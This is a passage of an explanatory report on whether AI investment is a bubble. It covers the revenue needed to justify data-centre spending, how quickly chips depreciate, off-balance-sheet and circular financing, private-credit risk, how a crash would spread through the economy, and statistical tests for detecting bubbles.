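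Developers' revenue alone has not yet reached $200 billion a year, let alone $600 billion. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, and a month earlier, Sacra estimated Anthropic's at $80 billion. But in 2023 even $200 billion seemed far off, since both companies were tiny. Cahn was right that revenue would trail spending for years, but anyone who sold AI shares in 2023 for that reason would have missed most of the boom.

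According to interest.co.nz, the consulting firm Bain estimated in 2025 that paying for the computing power the world will want by 2030 would take about $2 trillion a year in new AI revenue. Bain identified possible sources for about $1.2 trillion of that. Later estimates of the revenue needed are higher. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) describes a comparison of several independent estimates by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, which range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030.

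That is five to six times what the companies earn from AI now "under the most general possible assumptions", which implies they currently earn about $500 billion. Revenue would have to rise by 50% to 57% a year to grow that much in four years. A stricter definition of AI revenue makes the starting point much lower and the required growth much faster.

### Bernstein and Cummings, and the Brookings paper

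*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimated that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had together spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it.

They then used a discounted cash flow model to calculate the income that would justify the money spent, in effect reversing the formula for fundamental value. The six companies need $2.4 trillion in AI revenue over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion to earn as much on AI as on their existing businesses.

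In the next year alone they would need $520 billion to $850 billion in AI revenue, which Bernstein and Cummings say is three to four and a half times this year's figure. That implies AI revenue of about $180 billion this year, far below the $500 billion under the looser definition. The choice of what to count as AI revenue affects how alarming the shortfall looks almost as much as any forecast does.

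Bernstein and Cummings also say AI revenue must grow 13- to 45-fold within six years, which is hard to reconcile with their totals. $2.4 trillion spread evenly over six years is $400 billion a year, a little over twice the 2026 figure, so the requirement for money already spent is demanding but not absurd.

Their case is much stronger for the spending still to come. The six companies are forecast to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. The lower figure is roughly these companies' total revenue over the past ten years. Starting from $180 billion, AI revenue would have to grow by about 35% to 41% a year for a decade. Amazon's cloud unit grew by 39% in the past year, but Amazon as a whole grew by only about 24% a year between 2012 and 2022.

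The model assumes that the companies' cost of capital will not rise much, although interest rates were rising in September, as Peck (2026) points out in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. Higher rates would increase the revenue the companies need, as would excluding revenue from customers in which the seller owns a stake. The ten-year figure also doesn't account for the companies' ability to cancel much of the spending planned for later years if revenue disappoints. They would then need less revenue, but chip makers would lose the orders on which their share prices depend.

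Goldman Sachs also found in September that hyperscalers' AI revenue was below what they need to break even, Peck reports, but the bank is more confident that the investment will eventually pay. The disagreement is largely about timing, since Cummings also expects "trillions of dollars of profits" from AI, but later than the investments require. He and Bernstein compare AI with electricity, which supplied 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another thirty years to reach 80%. Factories gained the most only after they rearranged their floors around electric motors. Power stations lasted long enough for customers to make this change, but AI chips have a useful life of only five years.

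In his conversation with Krugman, Bernstein said that a Brookings paper had strengthened his suspicion of a bubble. He did not name it, but he probably meant *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September paper by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia. The paper bases its spending estimate on physical plans instead of company accounts. An AI campus that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, and that the total cost, including work on later projects, will be $10.3 trillion over eight years. At 3.6% of GDP a year, this would exceed the American investment booms in canals, railways, electricity, motorways and telecoms.

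The paper is mainly about cost and financing, but its figures can be used to estimate the revenue needed. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Under the assumptions of the $740 billion example, a one-gigawatt campus needs nearly $15 billion of revenue a year, and 183 of them need about $2.7 trillion. This is within the $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion range, although that range is for 2030.

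These estimates all rely on similar construction plans, which can change, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are right. In his own draft from March, Van Nieuwerburgh put the cost at $8.2 trillion and warned that shortages of power and chips might prevent much of the construction. In that case, the total revenue needed would be smaller, and existing data centres would be worth more.

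Hyperscalers may also have good reasons to build data centres even if AI revenue never justifies the cost. Research Affiliates' *Moat or Mirage* argues that underinvesting could cost them more than overinvesting. If Google might lose a search business worth trillions to a rival with better AI, an unprofitable data centre could be sensible insurance. Google's managers would be acting rationally, but its shareholders would still be worse off than if nobody had started the AI race.

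### How strong is demand?

Customers want more AI services than companies can supply. Amazon's cloud revenue grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than at any time since late 2021, and Google's doubled. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, Millward reports. He called demand for 2028 "striking". Jassy had a reason to emphasize demand because he was announcing a larger budget, but S&P Global found in March that demand exceeded supply at Microsoft and Alphabet too.

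A shortage shows that customers want more at today's prices, but they might want less at prices that covered all the costs. OpenAI had an adjusted operating margin of minus 109% in the third quarter, according to 杨, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Much of the difference goes on developing new models. OpenAI could in theory stop, but it would soon lose customers to better models. As long as investors cover part of the cost of AI, full data centres are weaker evidence of demand than they would be if customers paid the whole cost.

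Losses have been shrinking, however. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that in 2025 OpenAI lost $1.60 and Anthropic $1.76 for each dollar of revenue, more than double Uber's rate of loss in 2016. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss had fallen to about 3 cents per dollar. It has nearly covered its costs while growing very fast, which is the best single piece of evidence against the view that AI services can't pay for themselves.

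Some customers are trying to spend less. Besides the businesses that have capped their AI bills, Bernstein and Cummings mention large firms such as AT&T that have moved more of their work to open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. This hurts OpenAI and Anthropic more than the cloud companies, because open models still have to run on somebody's chips. The cloud companies lose revenue if customers switch to smaller models that need less computing power without using them more. If a task becomes 80% cheaper, customers must do five times as much of it for revenue to stay the same.

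OpenAI shows the clearest sign of weakness. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. That shortfall implies a target of around $62 billion. Revenue had grown by almost 50% between the second and third quarters, so the slowdown was abrupt.

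The report attributes the shortfall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. That can't be the whole explanation, because sales were flat from the end of September and the model came out only in mid-November. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), individuals and businesses both increased their spending less than OpenAI had expected. They may have moved to Anthropic or Google, in which case demand for AI as a whole could still be growing quickly. Or they may already be spending as much as AI is worth to them. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will help show which explanation is right.

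The evidence is also limited to anonymous accounts of two months' sales. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate, which a company can base on revenue from a quarter, a month or even a day. OpenAI replied that the run rate of its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing rapidly. Advertising has a run rate of $3 billion, about 6% of the total.

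Slow growth would be a serious problem for OpenAI because it has promised to buy so much computing power. 박 puts OpenAI's commitments to the end of the decade at about $750 billion, fifteen times its yearly revenue. Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. The company has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, but its commitments require it to spend much faster. If OpenAI cannot pay, the hyperscalers that built data centres for it will have to find other tenants.

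### How long chips stay useful

Technology companies generally expect AI chips to earn money for five or six years. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half.

Sceptics think these depreciation periods are too long. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So* repeats an estimate, popularised by the investor Michael Burry, that companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or about $59 billion a year across the industry. Correcting the accounts would matter to shareholders but would not by itself wipe out the hyperscalers' profits, since Microsoft alone earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year.

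Much of the dispute is over whether a "useful" chip is one that still works or one that still earns money. A chip may work for many years, but each new generation does the same job more cheaply, so the owner of an old chip has to keep lowering its price. Suppose Harrow Compute rents out a new processor for $4 an hour and pays 50 cents an hour for power and upkeep. If better chips push the rent down by 30% a year, Harrow's earnings after running costs fall from $3.50 an hour in the first year to about 17 cents in the sixth, and in the seventh the rent no longer covers the running costs.

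| Year | Rent per hour | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $3.50 |
| 2 | $2.80 | $2.30 |
| 3 | $1.96 | $1.46 |
| 4 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| 5 | $0.96 | $0.46 |
| 6 | $0.67 | $0.17 |

Harrow should keep the processor running for six years, as the optimists say. But the processor earns two-thirds of its money in the first two years, so the sceptics are right that it loses most of its value early. Harrow's accounts would not show this because they spread the cost evenly.

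Rents for old chips have not had to fall as fast while computing power is scarce, because customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones. Some old chips are therefore still fully booked, but that is weak evidence of what they would earn after the shortage, when all their owners would have to cut prices at once.

How long chips last also determines how much of the spending adds capacity and how much only replaces worn-out or outdated equipment. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable* calculates that replacements take more than four-fifths of spending if chips last two years, and more than two-fifths even if they last seven. A hyperscaler that stopped expanding would therefore still have to spend heavily to maintain its capacity, and its free cash flow would recover less than investors might hope.

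The main physical difference from the telecoms boom is that AI chips are in heavy use from the day they are installed and age within years, while much of the fibre of 2000 lay unused but lasted for decades. A one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, of which about $28 billion goes on computing equipment. If the owner went bankrupt and the campus stood idle for five years, a buyer would get little more than the buildings and power connections, which make up the other $13 billion. Even those may need expensive changes. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack can draw more than 100, so many older data centres cannot house AI equipment without a major refit.

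Unused fibre held down prices for years because it did not wear out. If hyperscalers buy too many chips and then stop, much of the surplus will be obsolete within about five years. Surviving companies will then be able to raise prices sooner than the telecom companies could, which is an advantage for their investors.

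## How the spending is financed and how a fall would spread

Surplus chips may be obsolete within five years, but a company that borrowed to buy them will still owe the money. Hyperscalers used to need little debt, because their older businesses paid for their data centres. A January paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, predicted that companies would have to turn from cash to debt (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). Free cash flow then turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers, according to the ECB.

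The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve counts other borrowers too. Its total was more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports. This borrowing made up about 31% of the year's new investment-grade debt outside the financial industry, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.)

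The largest companies can afford this borrowing. At an interest rate of 6.5%, $305 billion of bonds costs about $20 billion a year, less than a sixth of Microsoft's yearly profit alone. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, told members of the European Parliament in November that heavy issuance had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros. But these companies are probably still the safest kind of borrower in Minsky's scheme, able to pay interest and repayments with cash from their operations. Neoclouds and data centre developers are weaker, and borrow against larger companies' promises to rent what they build.

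### Promises that do not count as debt

Meta arranged financing for Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, without putting the debt on its balance sheet. The site belongs to a joint venture that is 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the venture sold bonds rated A+ with a yield of 6.58%. Meta pays rent, and under American accounting rules a company records a lease only once it starts to use the building.

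Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if the buildings are worth less than a set amount when it moves out. If a company guarantees $20 billion and moves out when the site would sell for $12 billion, it owes the other $8 billion. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Meta has recorded no liability for its guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. That may well be right, but Meta is most likely to move out when demand for AI is weak, and other companies will not want the buildings then either.

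The Federal Reserve estimates that seven large technology companies have more than $3 trillion in such commitments. Cape Fear Advisors, an independent newsletter, calculated a total of $3.18 trillion from the companies' filings.

| Commitment | Amount, mid-2026 | When the company has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Once the data centre is ready |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | As suppliers deliver, and under some contracts even if the company no longer wants the goods |
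| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | If, for example, a tenant stops paying |

Most of the $3 trillion is therefore the future cost of running and expanding these businesses, and the companies get buildings, chips and power in return. The total also adds up decades of payments at face value. Rent of $1 billion a year for twenty years counts as $20 billion, although at 6% interest it is worth about $11.5 billion today. The Fed warns that the figure is not directly comparable with debt. But a tenant with a twenty-year lease has to pay even if the data centre stands empty, so the ECB calls such commitments "debt-like in economic terms".

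The ECB's own count, which covers the same seven companies plus Anthropic, is more than $4 trillion. Anthropic's commitments probably explain most of the difference. The Bank of England's figure is also more than $4 trillion, but it covers only hyperscalers and includes their ordinary debt. Adding Anthropic to the others can count the same computing power twice. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Amazon leases a data centre to serve Anthropic, the total includes both Amazon's lease and Anthropic's commitment to pay Amazon for capacity in the same data centre.

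Guarantees are a small part of the total but the fastest-growing. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments at a campus in Ohio, where SB Energy is the developer and OpenAI will be a tenant. This deal nearly doubled the guarantees in the table. Nvidia has to pay if certain tenants become insolvent or fail to make up missed payments, and the maximum it could owe declines over twenty years. If OpenAI could no longer pay its rent, Nvidia would probably be selling fewer chips too, so it would have to make these payments when it was less able to afford them.

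If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the hyperscalers' credit ratings to worsen and the debt behind these arrangements to appear gradually on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. In December 2007, Citigroup similarly took back $49 billion of assets from vehicles it had set up to keep them off its books.

### One circular deal, step by step

The chip designer Broadcom supplies Anthropic with processors, and Anthropic covers the rent on them with $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom is therefore both supplier and lender. Under ordinary accounting, the two companies' books would look roughly like this:

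| | Broadcom | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| While Anthropic uses the chips | Records revenue, but receives no cash | Records a cost, but pays no cash |
| On the balance sheet | An asset of $42 billion | A debt of $42 billion |
| Interest in the first full year | $3.8 billion of income | $3.8 billion of cost |
| Owed after five years without repayment | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |

Investors can see from Broadcom's revenue that Anthropic wants many chips, but nobody can tell how many Anthropic would have rented if it had needed the cash straight away. The ECB describes demand in such deals as "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions".

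Broadcom's shareholders could lose far more than the amount of the loan if these rents stopped. If investors value the company at 20 times its profit, every $1 billion of yearly profit from the rents adds $20 billion to its market value.

If Anthropic's growth stalled and it could repay only half of the original $42 billion, Broadcom would have to write off $21 billion and any interest it had already counted as income. It would also lose future orders. It might get some chips back, but they would be several years old. Anthropic's shareholders could lose everything, because lenders are repaid first in a bankruptcy. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would lose much of the $276 billion they expect and would have to find other customers for the capacity.

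Amazon and Alphabet would also lose as investors. Both own stakes in Anthropic and have reported the rising value of those stakes as "other income", according to Lichtenberg. The size of such a gain depends on judgement. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and finds that the two companies' valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. A fall in Anthropic's share price would turn these gains into losses and lower Amazon's reported profits, even if Amazon's warehouses and cloud business were doing well.

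Supplier finance is nevertheless an ordinary business practice. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier often knows the customer and the equipment better than a bank does, and can find another user for the equipment if the customer fails. Accounting rules also allow a seller to record the revenue only if it judges that the customer will probably pay.

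Broadcom's $42 billion loan looks much sounder than the telecom loans of the 1990s. It equals 1.2 times Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026, while Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to four and a half times Winstar's yearly revenue. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from outside the AI industry. Broadcom also gets paid for the risk. With government bonds yielding about 5%, a 9% rate would cover a 7% chance of default each year if Broadcom lost half its money in a default.

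The main weakness of this defence is that the risks are correlated. A carmaker lends to millions of people who lose their jobs at different times, but Broadcom, Nvidia and the cloud companies all depend on a few AI developers. Bad news about demand would hurt all those developers at once, and some of their funding may also stop at that point. Rijo reports, for instance, that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

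### Private lenders and new shareholders

Much of the riskier debt comes from outside the banks. Private credit funds collect money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals and lend it directly to companies. According to the Fed, holders of the riskier parts of data centre debt include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which are funds that lend to businesses and often raise money from ordinary savers. Some of these holders are already under pressure. Their share prices have fallen, investors are withdrawing more than they put in, and some funds limit withdrawals, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's November report.

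American private credit amounted to about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) before the 2008 crisis. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) recounts this comparison from the ECB. Most private credit has nothing to do with AI, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds.

In May 2026 the ECB also modelled a severe shock to private credit, in which AI revenue disappoints and the losses spread. In this scenario, pension funds lost 5% to 6% of their total assets and insurers around 4%, while banks lost at most 1.3% of their equity, the part of their funding that belongs to shareholders. The ECB called the direct losses to the eurozone's financial institutions "limited" but said they could become more serious if lending to AI companies kept growing fast, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says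 private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. A pension fund can usually survive a 5% loss because it pays its members over decades, and they cannot all demand their money at once.

Banks have lent to some of these funds and developers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a group that includes large technology companies, data centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies. Most of that would be safe even in a slump, since Microsoft or an electricity company could repay its loans whether or not a neocloud survived. A 5% loss on the whole exposure would be about $50 billion, spread over several banks.

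Companies can also raise money by selling shares. SpaceX listed in June 2026, five months before Anthropic, and the newsletter writer Michael Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. If Anthropic sold every share it offered, it raised about $68 billion, more than enough to repay the Broadcom notes. Selling shares makes a company safer because it never has to repay shareholders, but it moves the risk to the buyers, including savers whose funds track a share index.

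The ECB warned that a wave of large share offerings could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Founders and early investors have good reason to sell when prices are high, but also when their companies need a lot of cash, as AI developers do, so the offerings are only weak evidence that insiders think the shares are overpriced.

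### Why debt makes a crash worse

In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied bubbles in shares and housing in 17 countries over about 140 years. They counted a price rise as a bubble if prices went far above their trend and later fell by more than 15%. Recessions were deeper and recoveries slower when the bubble had come with unusually fast growth in bank lending. Housing bubbles with such a lending boom did the most damage, while share bubbles did comparatively little if there was no lending boom.

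The crashes of 2000 and 2008 fit this pattern. The dot-com crash cost American shareholders about $5 trillion, and unemployment peaked at 6.3%. After the housing crash, unemployment reached 10%, even though lenders would have lost only $1.5 trillion if every subprime mortgage had become worthless.

The smaller loss did more harm because lenders had themselves borrowed heavily. Suppose a bank owns $100 of loans, financed with $92 of borrowed money and $8 of its own. If it loses $5, it has $95 of loans and only $3 of its own money. To bring its own money back to 8% of its loans without raising new capital, it has to shrink to $37.50 of loans by selling or calling in the other $57.50. Its sales lower the prices of similar assets owned by other banks, which then lose money and may have to sell too. A shareholder who loses $5 on stock bought with savings isn't forced to sell anything.

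The AI boom falls between the two. Its borrowing is growing very fast, but the American economy as a whole is not in a lending boom. Household debt is below its historical median relative to GDP, according to 樊, and business debt is still high relative to GDP but has been falling. Homeowners also have substantial equity in their houses. This makes a repeat of 2008 less likely.

The research is an imperfect guide, however, because Jordà, Schularick and Taylor measured bank lending, whereas much of the money for data centres comes from bonds and private credit. A fall in AI shares could therefore cause heavy losses among lenders without any of the study's warning signs. But those lenders mostly borrow less than banks did in 2008, and their losses would set off fewer forced sales.

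### How a fall would reach the wider economy

People spend less when they feel poorer. Gita Gopinath, until recently the second-highest official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's GDP, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She estimated that this would cut growth in American consumption by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, before counting any drop in investment.

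American consumers spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so Gopinath's figures imply that households cut their spending by about 3.5 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. Economists disagree about the size of this effect, partly because rich families own most shares and can lose a lot without changing how they live. If households cut spending by only 2 cents per dollar lost, consumption would fall by about 2%.

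Jason Furman's estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) is much smaller because he measured what the boom has added so far. Building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. If both effects reversed, GDP would be 0.6% lower than otherwise, which would hurt but might not cause a recession by itself.

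The estimates differ mainly in how much wealth disappears. The stock market's part of Furman's total, 0.3% of GDP, is a little under $100 billion. If each dollar of wealth adds 3.5 cents of spending, less than $3 trillion of wealth would produce that amount, compared with the $20 trillion loss in Gopinath's estimate. A loss as large as hers would require investors to lose confidence in American shares generally and give up gains that have little to do with AI.

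Cancelled construction would do less damage to the American economy than the amounts being spent suggest. Furman's figure for data centres is low because most of the money is spent on imports. If Amazon cancelled an order for Nvidia chips, much of the lost production would be at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. American builders and electricians would still lose work, especially in places with few other large projects.

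Other borrowers might benefit from a fall. The Bank of England thinks the demand for AI finance may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, an end to the boom would make borrowing cheaper for families buying houses and for other companies that want to invest. Lower rates would probably come too slowly to prevent the first losses.

Forced sales could spread a fall much faster. Hedge funds often invest with borrowed money, and they have more of it than at any time since the Federal Reserve's records began in 2013. When the shares they own fall, they may have to sell other assets to repay their lenders. The Bank of England found that such selling had already amplified market moves in the autumn of 2026. It thinks investors could also sell government bonds in a more severe shock, which would raise governments' borrowing costs. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November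 that complicated financing makes panic more likely because investors don't know who will bear the losses.

Both European central banks qualify their warnings. After companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, the Bank of England judged that spillovers to other markets had been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. The ECB thinks banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI assets, though they could lose money through their links with other lenders. It describes banks as "strongly positioned to absorb shocks", with plenty of capital and good profits. Lagarde found no significant effect on government borrowing costs from hyperscalers' euro bonds, but noted that AI borrowing was still at an early stage.

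These reservations deserve more weight than similar reassurances did in 2007, because regulators have since made banks hold much more capital. The reservations apply less to private credit funds and hedge funds, which those rules mostly do not cover. Limited spillovers from a fall that has partly reversed are also only modest evidence about a longer one, in which loans would come due and borrowers would have to find new money.

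Governments and central banks may also have less freedom to help than in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly. In late 2026 central banks were raising rates because a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England warns that high government debts have reduced the capacity to respond to future shocks. Central banks could still cut rates if a crash lowered inflation, but they would have to weigh the risk of doing so while energy prices were still rising.

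## Tests for a bubble before it bursts

Regulators and savers could prepare for a crash in AI shares if someone could reliably recognise a bubble while prices were still rising. Eugene Fama, who defined a bubble by its predictable decline, said in 2016 that nobody had found a statistical way to identify one. Other researchers have tried to identify bubbles using records of past booms, tests for accelerating prices, checklists and old magazine articles.

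### Industries that doubled in two years

For *Bubbles for Fama*, Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You searched American records for industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the stock market by 100 percentage points over the same period. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more at any point in the next two years.

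"Bubbles for Fama" identifies 40 booms between 1928 and 2012 in which a US industry's stock price at least doubled within two years. Of these, 21 ended in a crash within the next two years. An industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period, so a crash was almost four times as likely after a doubling. Larger rises were more likely to end in a crash.

| Rise over two years, both in total and beyond the market's | Crashed within the next two years |
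|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% |
| At least 100% | 53% |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) |

Average returns after the 40 booms were nevertheless unremarkable. The industries gained 7% in the first year and were back where they started after two. Those that crashed were down 42% after two years, while the others were up 46%. Health-care shares, which were among the others, doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. Even the industries that crashed usually kept rising at first. On average they gained another 30% and peaked about half a year after the doubling.

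These returns were about the same as the rest of the market's, as Fama would expect, but the rest of the market also did badly after these booms. It returned about 0% over two years, 10 percentage points less than government bills. An investor who moved into bills after each doubling would have earned more on average and avoided 21 crashes, although 40 cases are too few to be sure this would work again.

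A boom was more likely to end in a crash when prices accelerated or became more volatile, when companies issued many new shares, or when young companies gained more than old ones. The share offerings by SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 fit this pattern. Fast sales growth did not distinguish American booms that crashed from those that continued, so Nvidia's doubling revenue is less reassuring than it seems.

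During the dot-com boom, four American industries met the rule's test: software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment. Their booms were all part of the same event, so the 40 booms provide fewer than 40 independent pieces of evidence. The timing abroad varied widely. German technology shares met the test in March 1998, 23 months before they peaked, while Swiss ones met it only at their peak.

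AI shares probably met the test by the end of 2024. According to *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024. If Nvidia made up a quarter of the American chip industry's market value at the start, the industry would have gained about 180% even if every other chip maker's share price had stayed the same. The overall stock market rose by about 50%. Based on the historical record, chip shares then had about a one in two chance of falling 40% within two years.

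National stock markets have crashed less often after booms. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, examined 42 of them from 1900 to 2014. Of the markets that doubled in a single year after inflation, only 6.9% halved in the following year and 17.2% within five years. A national market is steadier because its many industries rarely collapse together.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You also measure losses from the peak, while Goetzmann measures them from the level reached after prices double. If an index doubles from 100 to 200, climbs to 300 and then falls to 170, the first study would record a crash because the index has lost 43% from its peak. The second would not, because the index is only 15% below 200. The first measure matters more to someone who buys late in a boom, and the second to someone who already owned the shares.

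*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extended the American industry data to 2024 and added an older dataset that begins in 1871. In both datasets, prices were flat on average after a boom. Crashes and further booms both became more likely, whereas Greenwood, Shleifer and You found an increase only in crashes. If only crashes become more likely, buyers in a boom are probably paying too much. If further booms also become more likely, the shares may just be riskier, and a high price can be reasonable given the chance of further gains.

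The evidence is even thinner for the American market as a whole. Of about 2,700 monthly readings since 1792, only 65 show share prices doubling within three years, and many of those 65 come from the same few booms. Within the next five years, prices doubled again in seven of the 65 cases and lost the whole gain in ten. Goetzmann and colleagues recommend treating precise odds from so few cases as "anecdote, not evidence".

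### Growth faster than a random walk

A doubling is a crude sign of a bubble because it ignores how the price got there. The economist Peter Phillips and several co-authors developed tests that look for acceleration instead. The tests start from the idea that share prices normally follow a random walk, in which past rises give no clue to the next change. In its simplest form the equation is

x(t) = μ + δ·x(t − 1) + a random change

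where x is usually the logarithm of the price, t is the date and μ is a constant. In logarithms, steady growth of 5% a year is a straight line, so it does not look suspicious. If δ equals 1, the price follows a random walk. If δ is greater than 1, the price is "explosive", which means that the higher it climbs, the faster it tends to grow.

A rational bubble would produce this pattern. If a Harrow Compute share contains a $10 bubble, its price rises by 8% a year at first. If the bubble survives for ten years, the price will by then be rising by about 12% a year, because the bubble grows faster than the rest of the price and has become a larger part of it.

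The test of Phillips, Wu and Yu works as follows:

1. Estimate δ from the first stretch of prices.
2. Add the next price, estimate δ again, and repeat until the end of the data.
3. Simulate many random walks to see how high the result can get by luck.
4. Date the start of the bubble to the point where the real result rises above almost all the simulated ones, and the end to the point where it drops back.

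Phillips, Shi and Yu later varied the starting point of the data as well, so that an early boom and crash would not hide a later one. Their version is now the most widely used. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, for example, applies it to house prices around the world.

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2009), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, dated the start of the dot-com exuberance to June 1995, a year and a half before Greenspan's warning. They thought this gave his remark "empirical content". But that date does not mark when shares became too expensive, because the Nasdaq was at about 1,000 in July 1995 and never fell below 1,114 in the crash. Someone who bought when the test first signalled a bubble and sold at the bottom in 2002 would have made a small profit before inflation.

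The tests give conflicting results for AI shares. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) applied the newer version to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla). They found bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the index and in every company except Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again found clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia.

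*Is There an AI Bubble?*, by the statisticians Abir Sarkar and Martin Wells, argues that the older tests detect bubbles too readily. Those tests assume that prices are equally volatile throughout, but technology shares have calm and volatile periods, and a volatile period can look like explosive growth. The 2009 method flags 11 of 12 AI-related companies for 2022 to 2026. It also flags 10 of the 11 that could be tested for 2018 to 2020, an implausibly high number for a period before the AI boom.

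Sarkar and Wells's version, which allows for changing volatility, flags only six of the 12: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, although the same method detects the dot-com bubble and dates its start to April 1995. The episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron were still under way when their data ended in early 2026.

They date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 and call its end a "collapse". But in October 2025, Nvidia was worth $4.7 trillion, far more than at any time during the supposed bubble. In these tests, a collapse can simply mean that the price has stopped accelerating, not that it has fallen.

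### When profits explode too

Prices can also accelerate because investors keep learning that future profits will be higher than they thought. Suppose investors require an 8% return and raise their forecast of yearly growth from 3% to 6%, one percentage point at a time. Under the formula for fundamental value, the price rises by 25%, then 33%, then 50%. A test for acceleration would probably indicate a bubble, even though every price matched fundamental value.

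*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem is by simulating stock markets. In these markets, a new technology speeds up dividend growth for some years before the effect fades, and investors always pay exactly the fundamental value. The test of Phillips, Shi and Yu should have given a false alarm in 5% of cases, but it did so in 93% when applied to prices and in 100% when applied to the price-dividend ratio.

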